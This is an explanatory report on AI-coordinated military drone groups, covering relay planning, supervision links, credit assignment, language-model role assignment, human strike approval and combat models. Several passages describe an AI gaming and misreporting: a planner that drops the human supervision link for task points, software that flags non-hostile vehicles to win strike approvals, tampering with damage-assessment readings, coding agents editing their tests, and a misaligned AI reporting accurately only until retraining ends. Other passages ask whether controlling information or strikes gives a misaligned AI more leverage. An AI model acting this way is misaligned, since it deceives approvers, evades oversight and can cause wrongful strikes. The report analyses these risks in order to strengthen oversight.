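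Relaying adds no value to the mission directly, so the software gives each relay task a virtual score to attract bids. This score is the bid on the distant task divided by the number of relays that task needs. For example, if the distant task is worth 10 and needs two relays, each relay task scores 5. If both relay aircraft have other jobs worth 4, both accept, and the team gains 10 − 8 = 2. But if their other jobs are worth 6 and 1, the first aircraft refuses, even though the team would have gained 10 − 7 = 3. The auction is fast partly because it doesn't search for every such combination.

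Ponda compared the algorithm, which creates relays, with two simpler ones. The first ignored the network, and the second predicted disconnections and dropped the tasks that would cause them. In simulated missions with six vehicles, tasks farther from the base were worth more but earned points only while the vehicle had a connection. The algorithm with relays scored highest when radio range was short. Once the range exceeded about 30% of the size of the area, the network mostly stayed connected anyway, and all three scored about the same.

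An indoor test with six wheeled robots gave similar results. In an outdoor test with three quadrotors, the relay version scored more than twice as much as the version that dropped tasks. The version that ignored the network had a negative score because its aircraft spent fuel on tasks that mostly failed.

The outdoor test also produced one disconnection despite the relay planning. A quadrotor reached its task early, finished early and moved on, which cut off another aircraft that was relying on it. The researchers later proposed making aircraft wait for the planned start time. In a mixed group, the same mistake could leave a strike aircraft near a radar after the jammer has left.

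These tests are good evidence that relay planning works in real time on a small team. They are weaker evidence for the example group, because the hardware tests used vehicles of one type that could all switch between tasks and relaying. The tests also left out jamming and strikes, though the same loop could in principle create a jamming task whenever a planned route passed a radar.

### What a relay costs

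Suppose a sensor aircraft could earn 10 points by inspecting a distant site, but only if the relay aircraft flies out and transmits the pictures back live. The relay would have to give up a job worth 4 points, such as passing data between two aircraft elsewhere. The planner chooses the inspection because the net gain is 6 points.

This calculation assumes that the sensor aircraft has nothing else to do, and it ignores fuel use. *Dynamic Mission Planning for Communication Control in Multiple Unmanned Aircraft Teams* (Kopeikin, 2012) gives the full test. A relay is worthwhile only if the reward it makes possible exceeds the sum of its travel penalty, the reward the relay aircraft gives up, and the reward the reconnected aircraft could have earned on tasks that needed no relay. If the sensor aircraft could have earned 5 points nearby, the net gain falls from 6 to 1, and a fuel penalty of 2 points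 would turn that into a loss.

Kopeikin also tested what happens when the virtual score for relaying is too low or too high. In simulations with six aircraft, Kopeikin multiplied that score by values from 0 to 4. With a multiplier of 0, the aircraft stayed near the base and did many low-value tasks. The team scored best at 1. Above 2, aircraft abandoned planned tasks whenever a relay task appeared, which often invalidated the prediction that had made the relay necessary. The software then deleted the relay task, and the team ended up relaying less.

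The virtual score is only a way to get aircraft to cooperate. The multiplier changed which tasks the team did and how much it achieved, even though it did not change what the mission was worth.

### A link that the planner is free to drop

If the sensor aircraft can instead store its pictures and bring them home, the inspection earns 10 points with or without the relay. The commander still wants people to stay in contact with the group, and the developers score this preference at 3 points. The plan then scores 10 + 3 = 13 if the relay maintains the link and 10 + 4 = 14 if it takes the other job.

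The planner moves the relay and drops the supervision link because doing so loses 3 points for supervision but gains 4 for work. It is correctly applying the scores the developers specified, so the fault lies in the stated objective. That is enough to explain the result without a hidden goal. A misaligned AI that preferred to work unobserved might move the relay to the same place, but here anyone with the list of scores can redo the sum and find the cause.

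Raising the preference to 5 fixes this case. But if a commander later marks the mission as urgent and doubles the value of every task, the other job is worth 8 and the planner drops the link again. The supervision preference is still 5, and the commander may not have known it existed.

The alternative, a fixed constraint, rules out any plan without the link, no matter how many points the plan would earn. The table shows what each rule does in the example.

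| How the link enters the plan | Other job worth 4 | Other job worth 8 | Relay aircraft lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required | Keeps the link | Keeps the link | No valid plan |
| Preference worth 3 | Drops the link | Drops the link | Carries on without it |
| Preference worth 5 | Keeps the link | Drops the link | Carries on without it |

The last column shows the weakness of constraints. If the only relay goes down, no plan satisfies the requirement, so the planner produces no instructions when the group most needs them. The aircraft would then depend on their lost-link behaviour. A strict requirement can also rule out useful missions from the start. CBBA with Relays treats a task as infeasible if it needs more relays than the team can supply, and the aircraft drops it.

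One compromise is for the planner to find the plans with the most contact time, then pick the highest-scoring plan among them. This produces a plan whenever one exists, and no amount of task value can outweigh contact time. Applied strictly, though, it would give up an entire mission for one more second of contact, so people would probably have to set a tolerance for lost contact time. For a group that carries weapons, ranking contact first is a safer default than weighing the approver's link against task value.

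A constraint also guarantees only the condition it specifies, so aircraft can stay within radio range while the network lacks the capacity to carry their data. Kopeikin, Ponda and colleagues, in *Multi-UAV Network Control through Dynamic Task Allocation*, simulated teams whose planner required every working aircraft to be within radio range of the network. With ten aircraft, the network could carry the tasks' data only 38.6% of the time, because several video streams had to share the same links. When the planner also modelled data rates and routing, the network could carry the data at least 98.4% of the time.

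Even the better planner predicted the network only for the moments when tasks began, so its plans allowed aircraft to lose contact while flying between tasks. For a strike aircraft, that flight is when the approver might need to call off the attack.

Links that fade at random make the choice harder, because no plan can guarantee that they will work. Kopeikin's planner had to meet a chosen confidence level, from 50% to 99%, that each link would carry its data. Higher levels made contact more reliable, but the aircraft did fewer and less valuable tasks. The mission score peaked at a confidence level of about 80%. Software that set the level to maximise the score would therefore accept more broken links than a person who wanted to be sure of stopping a strike.

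### Sharing credit among roles

Developers write the auction's rule for rewarding a relay, but a reinforcement learning system must learn from experience which aircraft deserves credit for a team's result. Training often uses a central program with information about the whole group, while in flight each aircraft acts on its own observations. *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Collaborative UAV Relay Networks under Jamming Atatcks* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses this arrangement to train relay drones to balance data flow against collisions and hostile jamming. All its drones do the same job, which makes assigning credit easier.

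The simplest method rewards every aircraft with the team's score. An aircraft that did nothing useful then gets the same reward as one that saved the mission, so learning is slow. A counterfactual method estimates how the team would have scored if one aircraft had acted differently while the others acted the same. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) cites COMA as an example. *Cooperative Allocation of Multi-Domain Heterogeneous Aerial Vehicles Via CASA*, by Fu, Song and Tong, applies the idea to dividing tasks among different types of drone.

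Suppose a mission earns 12 points if the relay and at least one of two strike aircraft take part. Removing the relay cuts the score to zero, so the relay's counterfactual credit is 12. Removing only one strike aircraft leaves the score at 12, so each gets zero credit, although the mission would fail if both were removed.

The Shapley value, from game theory, avoids this. It is the number of points an aircraft adds when it joins the group, averaged over every order in which the aircraft could join. The relay gets 8 and each strike aircraft gets 2, for a total of 12. The drawback is that the method takes a lot of computation. Eight aircraft form 256 possible subgroups and twenty form over a million, so software usually has to estimate the values.

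A role is hard to reward under any of these methods when its benefit depends on another aircraft doing its part. In the version of the distant inspection where the 10 points require the relay, the sensor aircraft tries the distant site perhaps 10% of the time early in training. A relay that flies out then earns the team an average of 1 point and gives up 4. The trip is worthwhile only if the sensor aircraft goes there more than 40% of the time, so the relay learns to stay where it is. The sensor aircraft then learns that the distant site yields no points, so it has no reason to go there more often.

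The benefit of jamming is also hard to estimate, because it is often an event that doesn't happen, such as a missile launch, and the opponent might not have launched the missile even without the jamming.

Developers can help by giving a support role its own score. In *Breaking the Pre-Planning Barrier* (2025), drones that collect data learn alongside drones that recharge them. The paper reports 30% better data coverage and 20% better charging efficiency than existing methods, in simulation. But a support score can distort behaviour, as the overvalued relay tasks did. A charging drone that learned only to charge efficiently might serve the nearest drone instead of the one the mission needed most.

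Some of the most direct evidence on sharing credit comes from teams of language-model agents that answer questions, not from drones. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) used Shapley values to assign credit when training a planner, which divides up the work, and the workers that carry it out. On one question-answering test, accuracy rose from 47.00% to 47.60% when only the planner received this credit and to 48.00% when only the workers did. When both received it, accuracy rose to 50.76%, a larger gain than the other two combined.

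*From Delegation to Coordination* identifies a problem with shared rewards that matters more for the information roles. A team can succeed despite a misleading report from one member, or fail despite useful evidence from another. Rewarding every member for success then reinforces the misleading report. A sensor aircraft that overstated a weak detection and happened to be right would learn to overstate the next one. The paper proposes judging individual reports as well as the outcome, which requires a person or system that can tell a good report from a lucky one.

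The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) finds that researchers have done the least work on assigning credit to messages and to the decisions of the program that directs the other agents. In a mixed drone group, the relay aircraft carries those messages and the planner makes those decisions.

### Language models that assign the roles

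Recent systems use a language model, either before the planner or instead of it, to turn an order into tasks for each aircraft. Their measured failure rates vary widely with the task. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026) turns one instruction into a reconnaissance mission for several drones. In 255 simulated missions with three different models, the drones failed to find the incident 4.3% of the time. All the drones did reconnaissance, so the model had to divide an area among them but not trade one role against another.

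Tasks in which the drones depend on each other's findings are harder. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* (2026) describes a test in which a commanding model had to collect numbers from three signs and add them up before sending a drone into a corridor. Across three commanding models, 77% of attempts failed. Giving the commander a map reduced the failure rate to 43%, with 30 attempts in each condition. Claude Opus 5 failed 20% of the time, and 60% with its reasoning switched off. Another model got the sum right but never brought a drone to the correct sign.

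The same study found that following orders and giving them are separate skills. A smaller model trained on drone data became much better at carrying out another model's commands, but as a commander it typically issued a single command for the whole fleet instead of assigning roles.

*RALLY* (2025) comes closer to role assignment because a language model on each drone chooses one of three roles. A commander pursues its own best option, a coordinator weighs gains and losses around the commander's intention, and an executor follows. These roles determine whose choice prevails and are unrelated to payloads. None of these systems had to weigh sensing, jamming, relay and strike against each other, so their failure rates are a poor guide to how a language model would handle the example group.

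The survey *LLM-Enabled UAV Dispatch* (2026) recommends using explicit optimisation to produce or verify the final assignment, because a plan can sound plausible and still be impossible to fly. This is sound advice, since an ordinary planner will catch an order that sends the jammer to two places at once or assigns a strike to a camera drone.

The planner won't catch a mistake about what the commander meant. If the order is "inspect the far site and stay in contact where you can", the language model could translate the second half into a requirement or into a preference worth 3 points. Both give the planner a valid problem, but in the earlier example the requirement keeps the link to people and the preference drops it. Entrants to the Orchestrator challenge will often face this choice.

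Reading the rule back to the operator would help, provided that it includes the threshold for the trade: "I will give up the link for any job worth more than 3 points." But *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (2026) notes that identical inputs to a language model can produce different behaviour in the swarm. The same order might be translated as a requirement one time and a preference the next, so the operator would have to check the translation every time.

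## Human approval based on the group's own sensors

Every strike by the example group needs a human approver's consent, but the pictures, positions and identifications behind each request all come from the group's own sensors and travel over its own relay. The approver therefore has no independent reference to check the request against, whereas an operator who checks a language model's translation of an order can compare it with the order itself. Two models from economics help to explain how much control the approver keeps, and experiments with aircraft identification show how people behave in a similar position.

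### The right to decide and control over the decision

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Shareholders, for instance, have formal authority over a company's board, but top executives may dominate the board, and the executives often rubber-stamp their divisions' proposals.

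In their model, a principal has the right to choose a project, and an agent investigates projects and recommends one. Either may or may not learn what the projects would bring. If the principal is informed, she picks the project she prefers. If only the agent is informed, she accepts his recommendation, because his favourite is probably worth something to her and a blind choice could be much worse. The agent then has real authority, although she could overrule him at any time.

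Suppose the approver has time to investigate one request in five independently, and the software has enough information to recommend a target 90% of the time. The approver then decides 20% of cases independently and accepts the software's recommendation in another 72% (0.8 × 0.9). In the remaining 8%, nothing happens. If the approver values their preferred target at 1 and the software's recommendation at 0.9 on average, the average value per request is about 0.85 (0.2 + 0.72 × 0.9). If the approver refused every request they hadn't investigated, it would be only 0.2. So an approver who accepts most recommendations unchecked isn't necessarily lazy or gullible.

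Approvers tend to check less as the recommendations seem better, because each check then gains them less. With the same numbers, one more investigation gains the approver 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.19, but it would gain 0.55 if the recommendations were worth only 0.5. Checking less is efficient if the recommendations are as good as they seem, but if they aren't, the approver has stopped making the checks that would reveal the problem.

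Aghion and Tirole find that overload and urgency also shift real authority to the agent, since a principal with many agents or little time investigates less. Targeting software can increase both pressures. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System and 20 people to match a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people during the invasion of Iraq. This presumably leaves far fewer people who could notice a wrong recommendation.

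Aghion and Tirole note in a footnote that the rubber-stamping result holds only if the principal prefers a second-best project to no project. If some projects would harm her and the agent can prove which ones, she can refuse everything until he has ruled those out. An approver would surely prefer no strike to a strike on a bus, and can therefore insist on evidence, but that evidence still comes from the software.

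### An approver who knows how the software reports

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) ask in *Bayesian Persuasion* whether a sender can influence a rational receiver who knows the sender is trying to. Their example is a prosecutor who must report the result of an investigation honestly but can choose how to investigate. The judge initially believes there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty, and convicts if that probability reaches at least 50%. By choosing the best investigation, the prosecutor wins 60% of cases, even though the judge knows that only 30% of defendants are guilty.

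The same method applies to a strike request. Suppose a sensor aircraft has detected a vehicle that is hostile with probability 0.4, and the approver consents if the probability is at least 0.8. For simplicity, the example assumes that the software can always tell whether the vehicle is hostile and that its objective rewards consent. Out of 100 such vehicles, 40 are hostile.

If the software reports nothing, the probability that a vehicle is hostile stays at 0.4 and the approver refuses every strike. If it reports all its information, the approver consents to 40 strikes, all on hostile vehicles. But the software can instead flag all 40 hostile vehicles and 10 of the 60 others. A flagged vehicle is then hostile with probability 40/50, or exactly 0.8, so an approver who knows the policy and calculates correctly consents to all 50 strikes, including 10 on vehicles that aren't hostile.

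No reporting policy can get more than 50 consents from this approver. Reports can raise the probability for some vehicles and lower it for others, but the average has to stay at 0.4. The split that gets the most consents puts half the vehicles at 0.8 and half at zero, which keeps the average at 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.4. The highest possible consent rate is therefore the starting probability divided by the approver's threshold. With a threshold of 0.95, it would be 0.4/0.95, or about 42%, hardly more than full reporting achieves.

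An approver who requires 80% certainty is implicitly treating a wrong strike as doing four times as much harm as a correct one does good. If each correct strike is worth 1, the 50 strikes, 10 of them wrong, are worth 40 − 10 × 4 = 0 in total, the same as refusing every request. With full reporting the total would be 40, so by the approver's own standard, the software's selective reporting removes the entire benefit of the sensors.

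An approver who trusts every flag without asking how the software chooses them does much worse. The software can flag all 100 vehicles, and the approver will consent to every strike, including 60 on vehicles that aren't hostile.

### A source the software does not control

Now suppose the soldier on the hill can identify a random half of the vehicles and reports over a separate radio. The approver follows the soldier's report when there is one and the software's flag otherwise. The table shows the results for 100 vehicles.

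| Reporting policy | Consents without the soldier | Wrong strikes | Consents with the soldier | Wrong strikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reporting | 40 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Flags one sixth of the other vehicles, and the approver knows it | 50 | 10 | 45 | 5 |
| Flags everything, and the approver trusts every flag | 100 | 60 | 70 | 30 |

The soldier halves the number of wrong strikes in both cases, and would prevent 90% of them by identifying 90% of the vehicles. This works because the software does not influence what the soldier sees.

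Even a little outside evidence is useful when the software reports selectively. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that their judge would benefit from gathering a little more information after hearing the prosecutor's result. The approver likewise consents at a probability of exactly 0.8, so any evidence against a flagged vehicle would make the approver refuse.

### Whether an AI has a known, fixed policy

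The limit of 50 consents assumes that the software's reporting policy is fixed in advance and that the approver knows it. Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that this assumption is realistic in some human settings. For example, US prosecutors must disclose evidence that favours the accused, and medical researchers must register a trial's design before they enrol anyone.

In one respect, software fits the assumption better than a person does. Developers can freeze a version, run it on thousands of vehicles whose identity they know, and measure how often it wrongly flags one, which is a more thorough test than anyone could give a human analyst. But the measured rate no longer applies if the software keeps learning or is updated, and it may not hold in conditions that differ from the test conditions.

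Suppose range tests found that the software flags one in 60 of the vehicles that aren't hostile, so the approver believes a flagged vehicle has about a 98% chance of being hostile. In the field, dust and camouflage nets raise the rate of false flags to one in two. The software flags 40 hostile vehicles and 30 of the 60 others, and the approver, relying on the range tests, consents to all 70 strikes. This results in 30 wrong strikes, although nobody has lied. If the approver had known the software's flagging policy, even a policy designed to deceive could have obtained consent for at most 10.

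Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that their result is an upper bound on what a sender can gain from any form of communication, even if the sender cannot commit to a policy. This bound is reassuring if the approver understands how the software behaves. That may be difficult with a learned system, and the approver's mistaken beliefs can do more damage than the software's strategy.

People normally correct such beliefs by finding out what happened afterwards. In the example group, the sensor aircraft also produce the damage assessment, so the assessment meant to confirm the first identification could repeat the same mistake.

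### How people respond to the advice

Human approvers don't apply Bayes' rule perfectly. They may rely on automated advice more than its accuracy justifies (automation bias), or reject it in favour of their own judgement even when the advice is better (algorithm aversion).

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied these tendencies in 9,000 adults from nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to identify an aircraft as their own country's or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had 10 rounds with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds and parts of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds, an adviser then offered an identification, and participants could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had been tested extensively or was still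 being tested, and whether its advice was right.

People with a little background in AI were the most likely to change an answer after AI advice. Their estimated probability of doing so peaked at 25%, compared with 20% for people with the least background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as overconfidence among beginners, who know enough about AI to trust it but do not see its limits.

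The pattern is plausible, but the differences are modest and the percentages don't measure automation bias directly, because they include changes from a wrong answer to a right one. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, barely better than chance, so it was reasonable for them to take advice from a supposedly well-tested system.

The follow-up by Kahn and colleagues is more informative because it separates good advice from bad. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, took the same test. The researchers compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the original survey. The comparison used the easier rounds, in which a careful look at the picture was enough to reveal the AI's mistake.

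The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these rounds, compared with 9.0% for the public. These percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. In rounds with wrong advice, the rates were 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjustment for differences such as practice scores.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice equally often, in about 45% of rounds, and conclude that people discount good advice more readily than they accept bad advice. The number of rounds makes this conclusion doubtful. AI advice appeared in four of the nine experimental conditions, so 236 cadets with five easier rounds each would have received it about 524 times. The analysis covers 516 rounds, nearly all of them, so it seems to count keeping an initially correct answer as rejecting the advice.

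### Whether training helps

West Point cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had undergone extensive testing as when it was still in testing. The comparison group changed their answers at almost the same rate in both cases. West Point teaches its cadets about AI and high-stakes decisions, which ought to lead them to make this distinction.

But people weren't randomly assigned to military training, and Kahn and colleagues say they can't prove that training caused the difference. The cadets were already better at the task, with 77% of practice answers correct against the public's 52%, and more of them had studied science or engineering. They also took the test three years after the public did. The gap remained after adjustment for practice scores and AI background, and neither predicted who would follow wrong advice. So the cause may be something else the cadets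 learn, or something about the people who choose West Point. The study is encouraging evidence that automation bias isn't fixed, but it doesn't identify a training course that would reduce it in other approvers.

Training can also do less when approvers can't check the advice. In the harder rounds of the experiment, one identifying feature was hidden, so participants couldn't verify the AI's advice, and the researchers left those rounds out of the error analysis. An approver whose only pictures come from the autonomy stack may often be in that position. With nothing to check the advice against, a sceptical approver can only refuse more requests, and will reject good targets along with bad ones.

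Too much distrust of an automated system can be just as deadly as too much trust. In 1988 the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

Long experience with a reliable system may make approvers less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. Aghion and Tirole's model would predict this, because the gain from checking falls as the recommendations improve. Approvers could therefore approve a rare bad request more readily from a stack with an excellent record than from a mediocre one.

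### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The clearest military cases of misplaced reliance on automation come from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 in separate accidents, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in its "identification friend or foe" system, which is meant to tell friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. In their account, an error in an automated decision aid set off a series of human and machine failures, and an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings made the accidents more likely.

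Ordinary errors got past people who were there partly to catch them, and nothing in this account suggests that the software was pursuing an unintended goal. Two accidents are too few to show how often crews miss such errors, particularly since nobody compiles a similar record of the times a crew caught one.

The cases also show why training individual operators isn't enough. If a unit's procedures tell the crew to accept what the system reports, even an operator with no automation bias may let an error through. Kahn and colleagues make a similar point about procedures that require more trust in an AI than its accuracy warrants, and they hold senior commanders responsible for such procedures. In a mixed drone group, the time limit on a request could have the same effect, because an approver has little real authority with only 20 seconds to respond and a rule that silence counts as consent.

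### Changing the readings

So far the software has only been mistaken or selective. In measurement tampering, a system changes the readings people use to judge it, so that the result looks good whether or not it is. Sending only three of twelve detections over a narrow link is selection, not tampering, because those three can still be accurate.

Suppose developers reward the autonomy stack for every launcher destroyed, and count a launcher as destroyed if the picture taken after the strike shows no intact launcher. The stack also controls the aircraft that takes the picture, so it could earn the reward without destroying the launcher if it photographed the site from an angle where smoke hides the launcher. A system that learns by trial and error could find this method by accident and repeat it because it scored well.

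Adding measurements helps only if the system can't influence all of them. Suppose a camera, a heat sensor and a radio receiver each wrongly indicate that a launcher has been destroyed 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong only 0.1% of the time. But if the system decides when and from where each sensor looks, it may be able to make all three misleading at once, and the 0.1% figure no longer applies. People who check for tampering by looking for disagreement between the sensors could then miss it, because the sensors would agree.

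Research on detecting this behaviour is fairly new. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) calls for more and better benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing detection methods. It also lists training a policy (a system that chooses actions) as future work, and says researchers should be able to do much of the remaining work with existing AI systems.

Developers have caught coding agents editing the tests meant to check their work, which is a simple form of tampering. Public accounts of demonstrations by L3Harris, Shield AI and Auterion include no similar case in a drone group, but they also don't describe any test for it, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that it hasn't happened.

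### Error, reward and deception

If people discover that the software flags one sixth of the vehicles that aren't hostile, they still have to find out why, and the approver sees the same 50 flags whatever the cause. The software may mistake lorries for launchers that often. Training that rewarded approvals may have taught it how many false flags the approver will tolerate. Or it may identify the vehicles correctly but deliberately misreport some of them to bring about strikes that serve its own goal.

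Changing the approver's standard could help show whether false flags come from a faulty recognition program or from software that is rewarded for approvals. If the approver now requires a probability of 0.9, a faulty program will still flag one sixth of the other vehicles. A flag will still indicate a probability of only 0.8, so the approver will refuse every request. Software that continues to learn from approvals will reduce its false flags until a flag indicates a probability of 0.9, at which point it will flag about 7% of the other vehicles. If the rate of false flags changes with the approver's standard and nobody has adjusted the software, the reward for approvals is a likely cause.

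Developers can try to fix such an objective by penalising wrong strikes, but the penalty has to allow for those that nobody discovers. If an approval earns 1 point and inspectors discover one wrong strike in ten, the expected penalty for a false flag is a tenth of the stated penalty, so a false flag lowers the expected score only if the stated penalty is more than 10 points. The inspectors also need evidence from outside the group, because a stack that can tamper with their evidence could reduce the share of wrong strikes they discover.

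Deliberate deception is harder to establish. One sign would be false target reports that disappear wherever the software can predict that an outside observer will be present. A recognition program that merely confuses lorries with launchers shouldn't improve because a soldier is watching. But training could teach the same pattern without any plan to deceive, since false reports would be penalised only where inspectors look.

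The distinction matters most when developers try to repair the system. Better training images should help a program that confuses two vehicles, and a better reward may correct a habit that the old reward taught. A misaligned AI that understood it was being retrained could report accurately until the retraining ended and then misreport again. Its test results would look just like those of a system that the developers had repaired.

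## Comparing control of information with control of strikes

A stack that misreports targets, whether by mistake or on purpose, can't destroy anything until weapons act on its reports, and those weapons are of little use if nobody can find the target. Military analysts have compared the value of sensors and weapons for decades, usually because a government had to choose which to buy. Their models partly show whether controlling information or controlling strikes gives an AI more leverage, but the answer also depends on factors they leave out, such as whether anyone would notice that something was wrong.

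### When information has value

According to Washburn, information has value only if a decision maker is uncertain and has the power to act on it. He shows how to measure that value using Griggs, Parnell and Lehmkuhl's study of bombing plans, which scored plans by the value of the targets destroyed minus the value of the aircraft lost. The expected score was 139.7 points when planners could match the plan to a weather forecast and 119.4 when they had no forecast, so the forecast was worth 20.3 points. It would have been worth nothing to planners who already knew the weather or had orders to fly the same plan regardless.

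Both conditions matter for the example group. A commander who wants to bomb a bridge needs little from the sensor aircraft beforehand, because the map already shows where the bridge is. If the target is a launcher that moves every few hours, the sensor aircraft may supply almost everything the commander knows about it. But if bad weather grounds every strike aircraft, the group cannot strike the launcher even with perfect information about it.

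An unarmed aircraft in an information role meets the second condition if it informs someone who has weapons. That could be an artillery battery or, as with the Predator near the Turkey-Iraq border, another country's air force.

False information is harder to fit into the theory. Extra information can't lower a rational decision maker's expected result, because the decision maker can ignore it. Washburn adds that this holds even against an opponent with exactly opposite interests, as long as both sides know the rules of the game. A player can do worse by learning more only if he is mistaken about which game he is playing and his opponent knows it. Washburn doubts that anyone can build a theory of disinformation on such an odd situation, since the player ought to suspect it.

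The situation would be less odd if the AI were misaligned. The approver would assume that its reports came from a tool that serves the commander. The developers would have given the approver no reason to suspect that it had other goals, because they never intended it to have any.

### What aimed fire is worth

The classic way to compare information with firepower starts from equations that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published in 1916. Two sides, R and G, shoot at each other, and each side knows where its opponents are:

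R′ = −gG

G′ = −rR

Here R and G are the numbers of units still fighting, and R′ and G′ are the rates at which those numbers change. The kill rates r and g are the numbers of opponents that one unit on each side destroys per day. *Optimal Allocation in Combat Models with Multiple Battlefields* (Slavík and Švígler, 2026) shows that rR² − gG² stays constant throughout the battle. Side R wins if this quantity is above zero, and side G wins if it is below. If it is zero, the two sides are at parity and wipe each other out. Because the formula squares the numbers of units but not the kill rates, doubling its units helps a side as much as quadrupling its kill rate.

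In 1962 Seymour Deitchman changed one of the equations to describe guerrilla war. In his *A Lanchester Model of Guerrilla Warfare*, the guerrillas (G) can see the regular soldiers (R), but the regulars fire into an area without knowing where the guerrillas are. The fewer guerrillas remain, the more of that fire misses:

R′ = −gG

G′ = −rRG

The quantity rR² − 2gG is now constant because its two terms change at the same rate. The rate for rR² is 2rR × (−gG) and the rate for 2gG is 2g × (−rRG), both of which equal −2rgRG.

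Suppose G has 50 units with a kill rate of 0.1. If R has the same kill rate and knows where its opponents are, it needs 50 units for parity. Now suppose R knows only that the 50 are somewhere among 100 hiding places and spreads its fire evenly over all of them. Its kill rate per opponent falls to 0.1/100, or r = 0.001, and R needs √(2 × 0.1 × 50 / 0.001) = 100 units for parity.

Whether R's fire is aimed or blind can decide who wins. With aimed fire, R's 60 units would defeat 50 opponents and about 33 would be left. With blind fire, R would lose all 60, and 32 of its opponents would survive.

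In this example, R does not know which targets are already out of action or which hiding places hold opponents. *Targeting, Deployment and Loss-Tolerance in Lanchester Engagements* (Atkinson, Kress and MacKay, 2021) treats these two gaps separately. Not knowing which targets are out of action has the same effect as halving the kill rate. Hiding the opponents among twice as many places halves the effective rate again. The table applies the paper's formulas to the example.

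| What R knows about its 50 opponents | Units R needs for parity |
|---|---|
| Where every surviving opponent is | 50 |
| Where all 50 started, but not which ones it has destroyed | 71 |
| 100 places where the 50 might be | 100 |
| 400 places where the 50 might be | 200 |

By this measure, the sensor aircraft can be worth as much as the entire original force, or several times as much if the opponent hides well. Deitchman concluded that attacking guerrillas could defeat a regular force with more soldiers and better weapons overall, if the guerrillas' tactics made up for their weaknesses.

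The equations fit large forces better than a group with three strike aircraft, and they assume that both sides fight until one is destroyed. They show roughly how information substitutes for weapons but can't predict the outcome of a particular mission.

### Better information or more weapons

A comparison of perfect information with none makes sensors look better than they usually are, because commanders normally choose between small improvements. Kress and MacKay (2014), in *Bits or shots in combat?*, built a model for the cases in between. A share δ of R's fire goes only to targets still in action, and the rest falls evenly on all the original positions. As Atkinson and colleagues restate it, parity requires

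gG² / rR² = ½(1 − δ) / [1 + δ ln δ / (1 − δ)]

where r is R's kill rate with perfect information. Without any information about which targets survive, R needs 71 units. At δ = 0.5 it needs about 55, and with perfect information it needs 50. The first half of the improvement therefore saves about 15 units and the second half only about 5.

Atkinson and colleagues compare a small improvement in information, such as a rise in δ from 0.2 to 0.3, with 10% better weapons or 10% more units. Better information helps more than extra units only when δ is below about 0.03, and more than better weapons only when δ is below about 0.15. On this evidence, a force that already aims a fifth of its fire should buy better weapons rather than better information.

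But this result assumes that R knows where all its opponents started. If they hide among so many places that blind fire almost never hits, only aimed fire destroys any of them. Raising δ from 0.2 to 0.3 then increases the effective kill rate by half, while 10% better weapons increase it by only 10%. In this case, better information helps more than better weapons at every level short of perfection, and more than additional units until δ reaches about a half. A search for a few launchers in a large area is much more like this case than like a battle against known positions.

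Washburn gives a counterexample. Two forces of 100 fight for four days, and Blue has to identify targets before it can destroy them. When Blue increases its surveillance rate from 2 to 5 and cuts its firepower from 0.5 to 0.3 in exchange, its survivors fall from about 62 to about 51. Blue was already identifying targets almost as soon as they appeared, so the extra surveillance was of little use. Washburn acknowledges that someone could set up the problem to favour information.

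The value of coordination varies just as much. *Internetting of Fires* (Olwell and Washburn, 2002) compares shooters who choose targets separately with shooters who follow a shared plan. With 10 equal targets, 20 shots and a 50% chance that each shot succeeds, a plan that puts two shots on every target destroys 7.5 targets on average. Shooters who pick targets at random destroy 6.4 on average and would need about 27 shots to match the plan.

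In some less uniform cases, Olwell and Washburn found that sharing information let a force achieve the same destruction with half the weapons. In other cases it made no difference. Coordination helped most when targets differed in value, weapons differed in effectiveness against them, at least some shots were likely to succeed, and the force had neither far too many weapons nor far too few. They argue that modern war meets these conditions because guided weapons are accurate, expensive and scarce. The example group also fits them well, since it has only three strike aircraft and would waste one by sending two to a launcher that one would destroy.

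### Links that let a force fight

The sensor aircraft improve the aim. If strike aircraft hold fire without a link, a relay determines how many of them can take part at once.

Atkinson and colleagues model such a limit with an example from the 1982 Lebanon war. An Israeli battalion of 30 tanks was climbing a narrow, winding road when about 6 Syrian tanks opened fire from a village. Only the leading Israeli tank could shoot back. The battalion commander retreated after losing three tanks in a row.

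If only a share μ of the force can fight at a time and the others replace losses, the effect is the same as multiplying the force's kill rate by μ(2 − μ). When half can fight, the factor is 0.75. When a tenth can fight, it is 0.19, and the force would need a kill rate more than five times as high to compensate.

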